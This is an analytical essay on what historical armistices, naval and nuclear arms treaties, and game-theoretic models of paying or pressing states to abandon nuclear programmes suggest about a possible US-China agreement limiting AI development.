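R. Harrison Wagner's *Bargaining and War* (2000) treats a limited war as a form of bargaining in which each side fights partly to change what the other expects from a fight to the finish. Min's evidence supports part of this. He used software to classify transcripts of the talks as more or less sincere and compared them with daily military reports. Both delegations discussed terms more seriously when recent fighting had favoured one side, and produced more propaganda when it had been indecisive.

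But the two sides in Korea did not move steadily towards agreement. In February 1952, for instance, the Communist delegation proposed the Soviet Union as a neutral supervisor of the ceasefire while Soviet pilots were secretly flying combat missions for the Communist side. Tuck points out in *Theoretical Perspectives on the Ending of Wars* that the chance of a clear victory had gone within twelve months, yet the war lasted three years. Information therefore better explains why the talks started than why they took so long.

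Reiter attributes the delay in ending the Korean War to doubt that the Communists would keep the peace. The United Nations Command held far more prisoners than its enemy, so a full exchange would have strengthened the Communist armies and made them more likely to resume fighting. Slantchev knows of no evidence that American leaders reasoned this way. He adds that the returning soldiers might not have strengthened the Communist armies, since the Soviet Union had punished its returning prisoners after the Second World War.

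Others explain why wars continue by looking at domestic politics. Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), argues from the First World War that leaders who expect punishment at home even for a moderate defeat may fight on in the hope of a better outcome. Stanley, in *Ending the Korean War*, argues that ending the war required a change in the ruling coalitions. In her account, Stalin was benefiting from the war and kept China in it, while domestic politics prevented Truman from backing down over the prisoners. Slantchev doubts that Stalin could have forced China to continue a war it wanted to end. He sketches a simpler story in which Mao fought on for his own reasons until Eisenhower threatened to extend the war to China, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened.

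Historians disagree about the timing, but agree that both sides kept their armies and that neither expected to gain enough from more fighting to justify it. For an AI agreement, what happened after the signing is probably more useful evidence.

### Why the Korean line has held

Either side could still have attacked in 1954, but the likely result had changed. In 1950 the North had faced a badly equipped South Korean army and few Americans. In October 1953 the United States signed a defence treaty with South Korea, and it has kept troops there ever since, so another invasion would have meant war with the United States from the first day. An attack on the North would also have risked heavy losses, because China had shown that it would fight for the North and Seoul lies within range of North Korean artillery. Nuclear weapons later made attacking more dangerous. The United States kept some in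 the South from 1958 to 1991, and North Korea tested its first in 2006.

Under the Korean armistice, both armies withdrew two kilometres from the front, leaving a four-kilometre strip where any large movement is easy to see. Checking the rest of the agreement went badly. The armistice banned new types of weapons, and neutral inspectors were supposed to watch the ports for them. The United Nations Command expelled the inspectors from the South in 1956 and renounced the ban in 1957, accusing the North of having already broken it.

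The Korean armistice's limits on arms lasted four years, while the ceasefire has lasted more than seventy. The ceasefire survived a North Korean commando raid on the South Korean president's residence in 1968 and the shelling of Yeonpyeong island in 2010. Deterrence has kept the armies in place, and the arms clauses have contributed little.

The Korean armistice is good evidence that enemies who completely distrust each other can stop fighting without disarming. It is much weaker evidence that such a settlement can stop a rival from getting stronger, because North Korea became a nuclear power behind the armistice line. Korea therefore offers some comfort to a government that wants an AI agreement mainly to prevent a war, but not to one that wants to keep a rival from developing a capability.

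### The naval treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty was meant to limit how strong its signatories became. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they struggled to afford. When they met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including many still under construction.

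The Washington Naval Treaty, signed in February 1922, allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio among the three largest navies was therefore 5:5:3. The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each, and the signatories agreed not to start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions.

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American strength, which it thought it needed to defeat an American fleet crossing the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese government's telegrams and learned that it would accept 60%, so Hughes held out for that. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same restriction on some of its own islands.

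The ban on bases mattered as much as the ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet lost 40% of its fighting strength when it operated across the Pacific without a base. The American fleet, with a strength of 5, would arrive off Japan with 3, equal to the defenders. The Japanese fleet, with a strength of 3, would arrive off Hawaii with 1.8 against 5. Together, the ban and the ratio left both sides with powerful fleets that could defend their own waters but had poor odds in the other's.

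The signatories sent each other the dimensions of new ships and otherwise relied on naval attachés, published budgets and the years a battleship spent in a dockyard, which made an extra one hard to hide. A ship's weight was harder to check from the outside, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their permitted 10,000 tons. Finke notes that several signatories violated the treaty, some only in spirit.

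Most of the competition moved to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so the navies built many at the maximum size. A 1930 treaty closed much of this gap by limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

Aircraft carriers also became more dangerous despite the treaty's limits. The treaty capped their total tonnage but let the signatories convert some of the capital ships they would otherwise have scrapped. Japan turned two unfinished hulls into the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Their aircraft improved throughout the 1930s, and both ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

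The limits on capital ships lasted almost fifteen years. Many Japanese officers had always resented the ratio, and the 1930 treaty angered them more. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the military gained influence over the government, which wanted an empire too large for the agreed fleet to protect. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

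On material grounds, Japan should have stayed in the treaty. American industry was far larger, and the treaty had given Japan a much better ratio than it could win in an unrestricted race, as the American building programme of 1940 soon confirmed. In the racing formula, p had not risen, but the people in power now valued success much more. Washington could not have detected that change by watching Japan's dockyards.

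The Washington Naval Treaty ended an expensive arms race, and none of its signatories fought each other while it was in force, so it would be unfair to call it a failure because the Pacific War came later. But it depended on Japanese governments that accepted a smaller navy than Britain's or America's, and those governments did not last.

### The agreements of 1972

By the 1960s, some American strategists had stopped treating disarmament as the natural aim of arms agreements. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. They left open whether this meant fewer weapons. More missiles on submarines, for instance, could make both sides safer, because an enemy that cannot find the submarines gains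 nothing by striking first.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972 that followed this reasoning fairly closely. One, an interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings for submarines. Each country could still destroy the other. The Soviet Union had more launchers, while the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover, and a lead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

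The second agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each side defend only two sites against missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. They reduced this to one site in 1974. The treaty limited defences because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop what is left of an enemy's force after a surprise attack. Suppose one country had 1,000 warheads and the other had 200 perfect interceptors. In a full attack, 800 warheads would get through. But if the second country first destroyed 850 of them on the ground, its interceptors could stop the remaining 150. By keeping defences small, the treaty made sure that even a successful first strike would bring terrible retaliation.

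Each government checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite. Silos and large radars are hard to hide from above, and both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal what the satellites were meant to observe. Satellites revealed at least one important violation, a large radar that the United States found in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it and agreeing to dismantle the radar. The response was slow, but one radar gave the Soviet Union no usable defence in the meantime.

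The interim agreement did not limit warheads, which were much harder for satellites to count than launchers. During the talks, the United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads that could each hit a different target. It eventually put 550 of these missiles in permitted silos, for a total of 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

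Multiple warheads also weakened the logic of the agreements, because they raised the reward for striking first while the launcher ceilings stayed the same. Suppose each warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo, so that two have a 91% chance. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses two missiles to destroy 0.91 of a missile on average and ends up worse off. With ten warheads per missile, a single missile can attack five silos and destroy about 4.5 missiles. Submarines at sea still made such an attack close to suicidal, which is probably why the imbalance caused anxiety but no war.

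The interim agreement expired in 1977, though both sides kept observing it while they negotiated a successor. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002. President George W. Bush said that it hindered protection against attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, as Finke recounts, and that relations with Moscow had changed since the Soviet collapse. The treaty restricted missile defences against all countries, so the United States could not build them against North Korea without withdrawing.

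The withdrawal also damaged START II, signed in 1993, which would have closed the gap in SALT I's launcher ceilings by eliminating land-based missiles with multiple warheads. This fix had taken about twenty years to negotiate. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia formally announced its decision the day after the ABM Treaty ended.

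### The end of New START

The last treaty in this line was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Unlike SALT I, it counted warheads as well as launchers. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 kept them from resuming. Outlook India reports that both governments then relied mostly on their own intelligence. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

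Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START. The six months passed without a successor. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Moscow says it also offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and never received an answer. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the absence of any treaty "extremely dangerous".

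Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first such talks between leaders since New START expired. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they announced dialogues on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but no limits. Washington wants China in any new treaty. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits.

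China's objection resembles Japan's in the 1920s. A cap based on present strength appeals to the leading powers but would keep a rising power behind. Neither Washington nor Moscow has disarmed or attacked the other since the treaty ended in February, so deterrence has held without it, as it did in Korea. But they have lost the limit on each other's deployed forces and the inspections that went with it.

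### Unconditional surrender as the case for removal

The Allies in the Second World War rejected any settlement that left their enemies armed. Roosevelt and Churchill adopted the demand for unconditional surrender at Casablanca in January 1943. According to *How do wars end?* (Strachan, 2026), they did so to placate Stalin, who wanted them to open a second front in Europe that year. A promise to fight to the end reassured him that they would not make a separate peace.

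Weisiger (2013) argues more generally in *Logics of War* that governments demand unconditional surrender when they conclude that the enemy's leaders are aggressive by nature and that losses in war will not deter them. A treaty with such leaders offers little security, so the victor has to replace them and often remake their society. Hitler had already broken several agreements, and it is hard to think of terms that would have made it safe to leave him in power.

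The results of past wars seem to favour disarming the enemy. After Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945, the Allies occupied both and dissolved their armed forces, and neither country has started a war since. North Korea's regime survived the Korean War still armed and became more dangerous.

Disarmament alone does not explain why peace with Japan and West Germany lasted. Japan created new armed forces in 1954 and West Germany began to rearm in 1955, both with American encouragement, and they regained much of the capability that the Allies had taken away. The lasting changes were in who governed the two countries and what those governments wanted, together with alliances that made aggression pointless. After 1918, by contrast, the victors limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men but did not occupy most of the country or control its politics. Hitler openly discarded the limits in 1935.

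Removal also took an enormous number of lives. Tuck observes that Germany could no longer win by mid-1944, yet it fought until May 1945. Weisiger calculates that the 10% of wars that are both long and intense account for 86% of battle deaths over two centuries, and finds that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly wars. Even then, the victors had to bargain a little. Strachan argues that all wars end with negotiation, even those that lead to unconditional surrender, and Japan asked about the emperor's position before it surrendered.

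In the cases Weisiger studies, a state that fears decline attacks first because it wrongly believes that its target is hostile. The target knows it had no hostile intentions, so it dismisses the attacker's explanation as an excuse and concludes that the attacker is aggressive by nature and cannot be deterred. A preventive strike on a rival's AI programme could lead the victim to the same conclusion, and it might then refuse any settlement.

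### Which conflicts get a settlement

Governments settle where a settlement already looks likely to work, so the record of settlements can't be compared with that of removal as if governments had chosen between them at random. The Korean armistice came after both sides had learned they could not win, and the naval treaty came when all three leading naval powers wanted to save money. The ABM Treaty banned large defences that neither side knew how to make effective. The United States closed its one permitted site in 1976, months after the site became operational, and left the treaty once it thought a smaller defence might be worth having.

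George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. By that argument, the thirty years of the ABM Treaty are weak evidence that two governments would comply with a limit on something they both badly want, such as AI.

The bias also runs the other way, because governments demand removal from the enemies they trust least. Removal is therefore used in the hardest cases, and its toll partly reflects how bad those cases were. Some settlements also involve hard cases. Virginia Page Fortna, in *Peace Time* (2004), compared ceasefires between states since the Second World War and tried to allow for how difficult each one was. She found that those with stronger provisions, such as demilitarised zones, lasted longer. This suggests that an agreement's design has some effect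 of its own, though the size of that effect can't be judged from three famous cases.

### Limits on a technology that keeps improving

A ceiling on training compute would probably play out more like the history of multiple warheads than that of cruisers. Cruisers were additional ships that other navies could see and count, whereas new warheads went into existing silos and made each permitted launcher more powerful. Better algorithms would similarly make each permitted chip more powerful, and satellites would not detect the improvement.

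The effect could be large even over a short treaty. If, hypothetically, developers doubled training efficiency every year, then after five years a fixed ceiling would allow the equivalent of 32 times the original compute. To hold capability steady, the signatories would have to cut the ceiling to 1/32 of its original level. An agreement that initially let everyone keep their machines would then require them to give up, or at least stop using, nearly all of their permitted training capacity. The signatories would also have to agree on how fast efficiency was rising, though each would have reasons to keep its own methods secret.

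Negotiators would also have less time. The SALT talks took two and a half years, long enough for the United States to deploy the weapon that undid much of the launcher ceiling. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, draw on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison to argue that AI is developing faster than nuclear weapons did, so the state of the art may change before a negotiation ends. They also note that private companies are driving AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Warning times are shorter too, since the quickest frontier data centre that Finke cites took about four months to build, compared with four years for the battleship *Yamato*.

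The restrictions on Pacific bases and missile defences may carry over to AI better than the numerical ceilings. In both cases the rivals kept their main weapons and limited something else that would have made an attack worthwhile. Two AI powers could similarly leave each other's models alone and restrict the systems that might let one of them escape nuclear retaliation, such as large missile defences or networks for tracking submarines. That would reduce the military value of winning the race without anyone having to measure an algorithm. The restricted systems need interceptors, radars, sensors and ships, which are slow to build and fairly easy to count. The restrictions would not address engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI, and a very capable system might find a route to dominance that the negotiators had not thought of.

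## When a state can be paid or pressed to stop a weapons programme

The treaties of 1922 and 1972 restrained states that already had battleships or missiles. A state that stops a weapons programme gives up weapons it doesn't have yet, and the other side often cannot tell how close it was to having them. Political scientists have developed a theory of such deals for nuclear weapons, mostly with the United States and a much weaker country in mind.

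### Watching and waiting

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model two states, A and B, bargaining over a dispute. B can invest in nuclear weapons, and A watches B's programme and can attack to stop it. In an early version, which they wrote for Coe's dissertation, A already has nuclear weapons, and B has to pass two stages, such as enriching uranium and then building a working bomb. Progress depends partly on luck, so neither side knows when B will finish. A sometimes learns which stage B has reached but often learns nothing. Once B succeeds, everyone knows, for instance because B tests a bomb.

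B always invests unless A offers it something to stop, because the programme costs B nothing in this version and a state with the bomb gets better terms. A then decides whether to attack. Let p be B's present chance of winning a war, Δ the rise in that chance if B gets the bomb, and a and b the losses that a war would cause A and B in every period from then on. Suppose A knows that B is in the final stage and will succeed in any given period with probability λ.

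As in the two-period example, a B that expects to be stronger soon may let A take the whole stake for now. That is worth 1, whereas a war would give A 1 − p − a. Waiting one period therefore gains A up to p + a. But if B succeeds, A gets only 1 − p − Δ + b in every later period, which is Δ − a − b less than a war would have given it. A attacks if the expected loss is larger than the gain:

λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (Δ − a − b) > p + a.

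As before, δ is the weight both states give to the next period, and δ/(1 − δ) converts a loss in every future period into its value today. In an example with invented numbers, p and Δ are each 0.2, a and b are each 0.03, δ is 0.95 and a period is one year. A then attacks once B's yearly chance of success passes about 9%. If a and b together exceed Δ, the left side is negative and A never attacks, however close B is to success.

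A rarely has such good information. Suppose B has a 30% chance each year of passing the first stage and a 10% chance of passing the second and final stage. By the formula in Bas and Coe's appendix, if A hears nothing for five years, it should put the probability that B has reached the second stage at 77%, and after ten years at 94%. If the second stage is easier than the first, with a 50% chance each year, the estimate never rises above about 43%, because B would probably have tested a bomb by now if it had got that far.

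So A may attack because it has learned that B is in the final stage, or because it has heard nothing for too long. In the second case the war can be a mistake, with B seeking the bomb but further from it than A feared. A can also wait too long, as the Soviet test of 1949 showed. Bas and Coe argue that a programme's progress, and what intelligence services believed about it, explain most historical confrontations of this kind.

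Two common policies can backfire in the model. If A makes B's work harder, A can also wait longer before attacking, and B may get the bomb in that time. Somewhat better intelligence can have the same effect if A's intelligence was poor. Both results depend on A changing how long it waits. If A attacks as early as before, slowing B's final stage does reduce the chance that B gets the bomb.

### Why a deal needs a threat behind it

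*Give peace a (second) chance* (Bas and Coe, 2018) shows that A and B can agree to stop the programme only if costly conflict would occur without the agreement. The dissertation version explains why. B must get more from the deal than it would without one, or it has no reason not to cheat. A must get at least as much as it would without one, or it won't offer the deal. Both conditions can hold only if the deal saves something that would otherwise be lost, and in this model only conflict destroys anything. If A would tolerate B's bomb rather than fight, a deal would save nothing for them to share.

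Suppose that A does threaten war, and let τ be the chance that it catches B cheating in a given year. B keeps the deal if its share of the stake is at least

p − b + Δ × λ/(λ + τ(1 − λ)).

The first part, p − b, is what B would get from a war. The rest is the gain from breakout, weighted by the chance that B succeeds before A catches it. A will offer at most p + a, because it would rather fight than offer more. The table applies these conditions to the earlier numbers, with τ at 0.8.

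| B's chance of success each year | What A does without a deal | Smallest share that stops B | Largest share A will offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Tolerates the programme | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Attacks | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 20% | Attacks | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 30% | Attacks | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At 5%, A can punish cheating only by withdrawing its offer, so B still needs 0.19 to stop. A would lose less by giving B that much than by going to war, but it refuses because it would lose only 0.18 by tolerating the programme. At 30%, A's threat of war is credible, but B is so close to success that A cannot offer enough to stop it.

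A lower cost of war does not always help A. If A halves the cost to both sides, the deal at 20% fails, because A will offer at most 0.215 and B needs 0.233. Avoiding war saves A less than before, so it has less to share. But if A was previously unwilling to fight, a lower cost can make its threat believable and a deal possible. In this model, better detection always makes a deal easier, while better intelligence when there is no deal does not always do so.

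### Early deals, late deals and the gap between them

The table describes a programme that A knows to be in its final stage. Bas and Coe's 2018 theory covers the whole life of a programme, and they find that deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when A believes it is nearing success.

A punishes a breach of an early deal with sanctions and a breach of a late deal with immediate conflict. Despite the harsher threat, a late deal also has to offer B more, because B is giving up a bomb it could have soon. The gap between early and late deals probably arises because sanctions no longer deter B at that stage, but A is not yet alarmed enough for B to believe that A would attack.

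The effect of sanctions depends on the state they threaten. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that the threat of sanctions deters states that depend on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Since the late 1970s, only isolated regimes, which sanctions hurt least, have pursued nuclear weapons. The sanctions that the United States actually imposes therefore mostly fail, which makes the policy look less effective than it is.

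Bas and Coe find that a state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and continue its programme. Suppose A threatens war if B breaks an early deal, and B breaks it and reaches the final stage. A could then carry out its threat, but a late deal would be better for both of them than a war. B can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Some states may even start a programme mainly in the hope of being paid to stop.

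Coe's dissertation gives one reason A's threat to enforce an agreement could be believable. The United States deals with many states that might want the bomb, so it may fight over one broken agreement, even at a loss, to keep its other agreements believable. The threat is also easier to believe in a late deal, because A knows that if it lets B cheat once and simply starts again, B has every reason to cheat a second time.

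Bas and Coe compared these predictions with the record of deals over nuclear programmes and report that the record supports them. But very few states have had such programmes, and in the dissertation version they warn that luck drives much of what happens in each case. The record can show that the theory fits what governments did, but it would be hard to use it to distinguish the theory from a rival explanation that also predicted deals at the beginning and the end. The argument that a deal needs a saving to share does not depend on that record and is the stronger part of the theory.

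### Paying a state not to build

The expense of building a bomb can make a deal possible. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) analyses bargaining in which a state has to pay to become stronger. Spaniel's *Bargaining over Proliferation*, from Game Theory 101, separates the cases that arise when state A wants to stop state B from building a bomb. If B fears a preventive attack, A can deter it with the threat alone. If building would cost B more than it gained, B needs no persuading. A has to make concessions only if B would otherwise build.

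A simplified version shows how large those concessions must be. Suppose B can pay a one-time cost k now and have the weapon in the next period, after which it gets Δ more in every period. If it holds back, A gives it an extra g in every period instead. B holds back if

δg/(1 − δ) ≥ δΔ/(1 − δ) − k.

To keep B from arming, A must offer a stream of concessions worth at least B's gain from arming minus the cost of building. With Δ at 0.2 and δ at 0.95, arming is worth 3.8 to B today. If building costs 2, A has to concede about 0.095 in each period. If it costs 1, A has to concede about 0.147, and if it is free, the full 0.2. If building costs more than 3.8, B won't build even if A offers nothing.

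When building costs 2, both sides gain from the bargain, because A avoids conceding 0.2 to an armed B and B saves the cost of building. A never threatens war here. Bas and Coe reach a different result because their basic model treats the programme as free, so only conflict wastes anything. When they make the programme costly, a deal becomes easier to enforce, but war becomes more likely if there is no deal.

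If such bargains exist, it is puzzling that any state builds the bomb. One of Spaniel's answers, in the abstract of his talk *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI, 2016), is that a state may expect to lose the ability to build later. Once B could no longer build, A would have no reason to keep making concessions, so B builds while it still can. Export controls that threaten to close off a programme in a few years could therefore speed it up.

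### Two superpowers against everyone else

President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, although more than 30 states have explored the option, according to *Durable Institution Under Fire*. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) presents rewarding states for restraint as one of several reasons the number has stayed low.

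Coe and Vaynman (2015) emphasise cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept their own arsenals and together coerced some of the states that wanted nuclear weapons. Each superpower had learned how badly a newly nuclear ally could disrupt its alliance. Maddux (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, summarises their reason for acting jointly as sharing the burden of enforcement and avoiding exploitation by the other. A superpower that punished its own allies while its rival was lenient with its own would have lost influence without gaining anything in return.

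The superpowers can sustain coercion on this scale only if most states comply willingly. If 30 states could build a bomb and 27 are content not to, the superpowers have only three to deal with. Willing compliance also depends on coercion, because a state will more readily give up the bomb if it expects someone to stop its neighbours too. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out or broke the rules. They conclude that the treaty system has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

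The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in Maddux's forum, thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear West Germany and to the nuclear parity that forced both superpowers to accept the existing order in Europe. Cooperation also lapsed when other goals took priority, as when Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

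### Two AI powers of similar strength

This research is about nuclear weapons, and applying its results to the United States and China is an inference less secure than the theory itself. The superpower cartel is probably the part that best applies to AI, though Washington and Beijing would still need most other countries to comply willingly, perhaps in return for access to AI services. Rivalry could also undermine the arrangement. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that this is happening to the nuclear arrangement.

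The theory fits a deal between the two powers themselves much less well. Bas and Coe assume that A is clearly stronger and can attack without unbearable losses. War between two nuclear powers would be so destructive that it helps them to settle their disputes, but this also takes away the threat behind a late deal. Sanctions are a weaker substitute, especially against a country that makes its own chips and doesn't rely on Washington for its security.

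Both countries are also developers, which changes what they can offer. In the nuclear models, A gives up territory, money or influence, but an AI power can offer its own restraint and punish cheating by resuming its own programme. That threat is credible because the state would want to resume anyway. Two equal powers might not need to offer anything else. If one is ahead, it gives up more by stopping, and the one behind may hold out for better terms as it catches up, like a state that waits for a late deal.

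In the nuclear models, everyone can see when the weapon is finished, but AI has no equivalent of a test explosion, so a government may not know whether it is negotiating early or late. Progress may also come in steps that are each too small to fight over. In the earlier example, the cost of war is 0.06, so A would tolerate a step that raised B's chance of winning by 0.05. Four such steps would raise it by 0.2, which A might have fought to prevent if it had come in a single step. A government that looked ahead would count all four, but only if it was confident that the later steps were coming.

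Commercial value weakens the case for buying restraint more than anything else does. Suppose B's AI programme pays for itself and earns a further 0.1 in every period, on top of a Δ of 0.2. B then needs 0.3 to stop, but A saves only the 0.2 it would have conceded to a stronger B, so no payment satisfies both. An agreement that left B's commercial systems alone and restricted only those with a large military use would lower the price, if inspectors could tell the two kinds of system apart.

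Shared danger, by contrast, makes a deal easier to reach. If both governments believe that racing could end in an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, each will count that risk against building. Each will then accept a smaller inducement to hold back, and both will gain from a deal even if neither would ever attack the other. But this depends on what the governments believe, because a leader who dismisses the danger will still demand the full inducement.

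## Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran: programmes removed, frozen and limited

There are few cases on which to base a theory of nuclear deals, and four of them differ in how much of its nuclear programme the weaker state lost. Bombing and inspections eliminated almost all of Iraq's programme. Libya let American aircraft and ships remove its equipment. North Korea shut down its plants but kept them, and Iran continued to enrich uranium within agreed limits.

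A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a separate plant has to extract it. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. To enrich it, a state spins it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges until the share reaches about 90%. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concentrate on the plants that extract plutonium or enrich uranium. Nuclear breakout time usually means how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. Building a working weapon takes longer, and outsiders can rarely tell how much longer.

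### The strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started operating.

Supporters of preventive attacks often cite the strike on Osirak as the one that worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, argued that even a modest delay was enough, because it kept Saddam from getting the bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspectors stopped him for good.

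Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that there was much to delay, because Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. Even an advanced bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The Israelis thought the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, the French 4, the Iraqis 2, and the CIA 1. Iraq could have had enough for a bomb within a year on the Israeli figure, or after five years on the CIA's. But diverting that much would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. France also supplied the fuel and could have stopped sending it.

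After the strike, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a bomb. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors kept confirming that the bombed reactor was inoperable while the weapons work continued elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, and Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

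Jeremy Tamsett has made the most careful case that the strike on Osirak worked. He argues that the strike forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems it could not solve in time. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than anyone else estimated, and that Iraqi scientists had not finished designing a bomb by 1991 anyway.

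Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's attack on Osirak pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a bomb to December 1979, which would mean that Iraq was already seeking one before the attack. That date comes from the memoirs of the Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, and several people who knew the programme have questioned his reliability.

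The strike probably delayed one route to the bomb and increased Iraq's effort on another. Israel ended up better off mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. If he had not invaded, then by Jafar's estimate he would have had the material for a bomb about twelve years after the strike, and no inspectors would have been looking in the right places.

### Iraq after 1991: disarmed but not believed

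In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Sanctions would stay in place until it did. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that UN inspectors made considerable progress over the next seven years in dismantling and monitoring Iraq's weapons programmes.

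Saddam at first tried to hide some of his weapons. In the summer of 1991 he changed his mind and had them destroyed, but his officials kept no records that could prove it, according to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*. Iraq had got rid of most of its arsenal, but it kept a biological weapons plant that UN inspectors did not destroy until 1996.

After Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, Baghdad admitted to far more than it had before, including its biological weapons. Inspectors and American officials concluded that there must be still more to find. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how each new admission made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, as did continued denial. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) quotes Saddam asking his advisers, "We can have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors;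 which do you want?" The inspectors left in 1998.

Helfont reports that historians have found no sign, in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records, that Saddam encouraged doubts about his weapons to deter Iran, though many people still believe he did. In one closed meeting Saddam told his leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". The transparency-security trade-off partly explains why he did not account fully for the deception. He had given the job of hiding weapons to the same secret agency that protected him from coups. A full account would have required opening that agency to inspectors, some of whom worked with American intelligence, while Washington was trying to overthrow him.

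The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq and questioned its captured leaders after the invasion, concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily decayed, although he stopped the scientists from leaving their jobs and later raised their pay. Chemical and biological capabilities had lasted better. In 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and it could have restarted a basic biological programme within weeks or months. Removal therefore worked best against nuclear weapons, because they needed the largest and most specialised plants, whereas ordinary chemical factories and a few trained biologists were enough for chemical and biological weapons.

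The same investigators found that Saddam meant to rebuild some of these weapons once sanctions ended. This is the best argument for keeping the sanctions, since lifting them as a reward for disarmament would have removed his main reason to stay disarmed. It is a weaker argument for an invasion, because inspectors had returned in November 2002 and Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range when the approaching war forced them to leave in March 2003.

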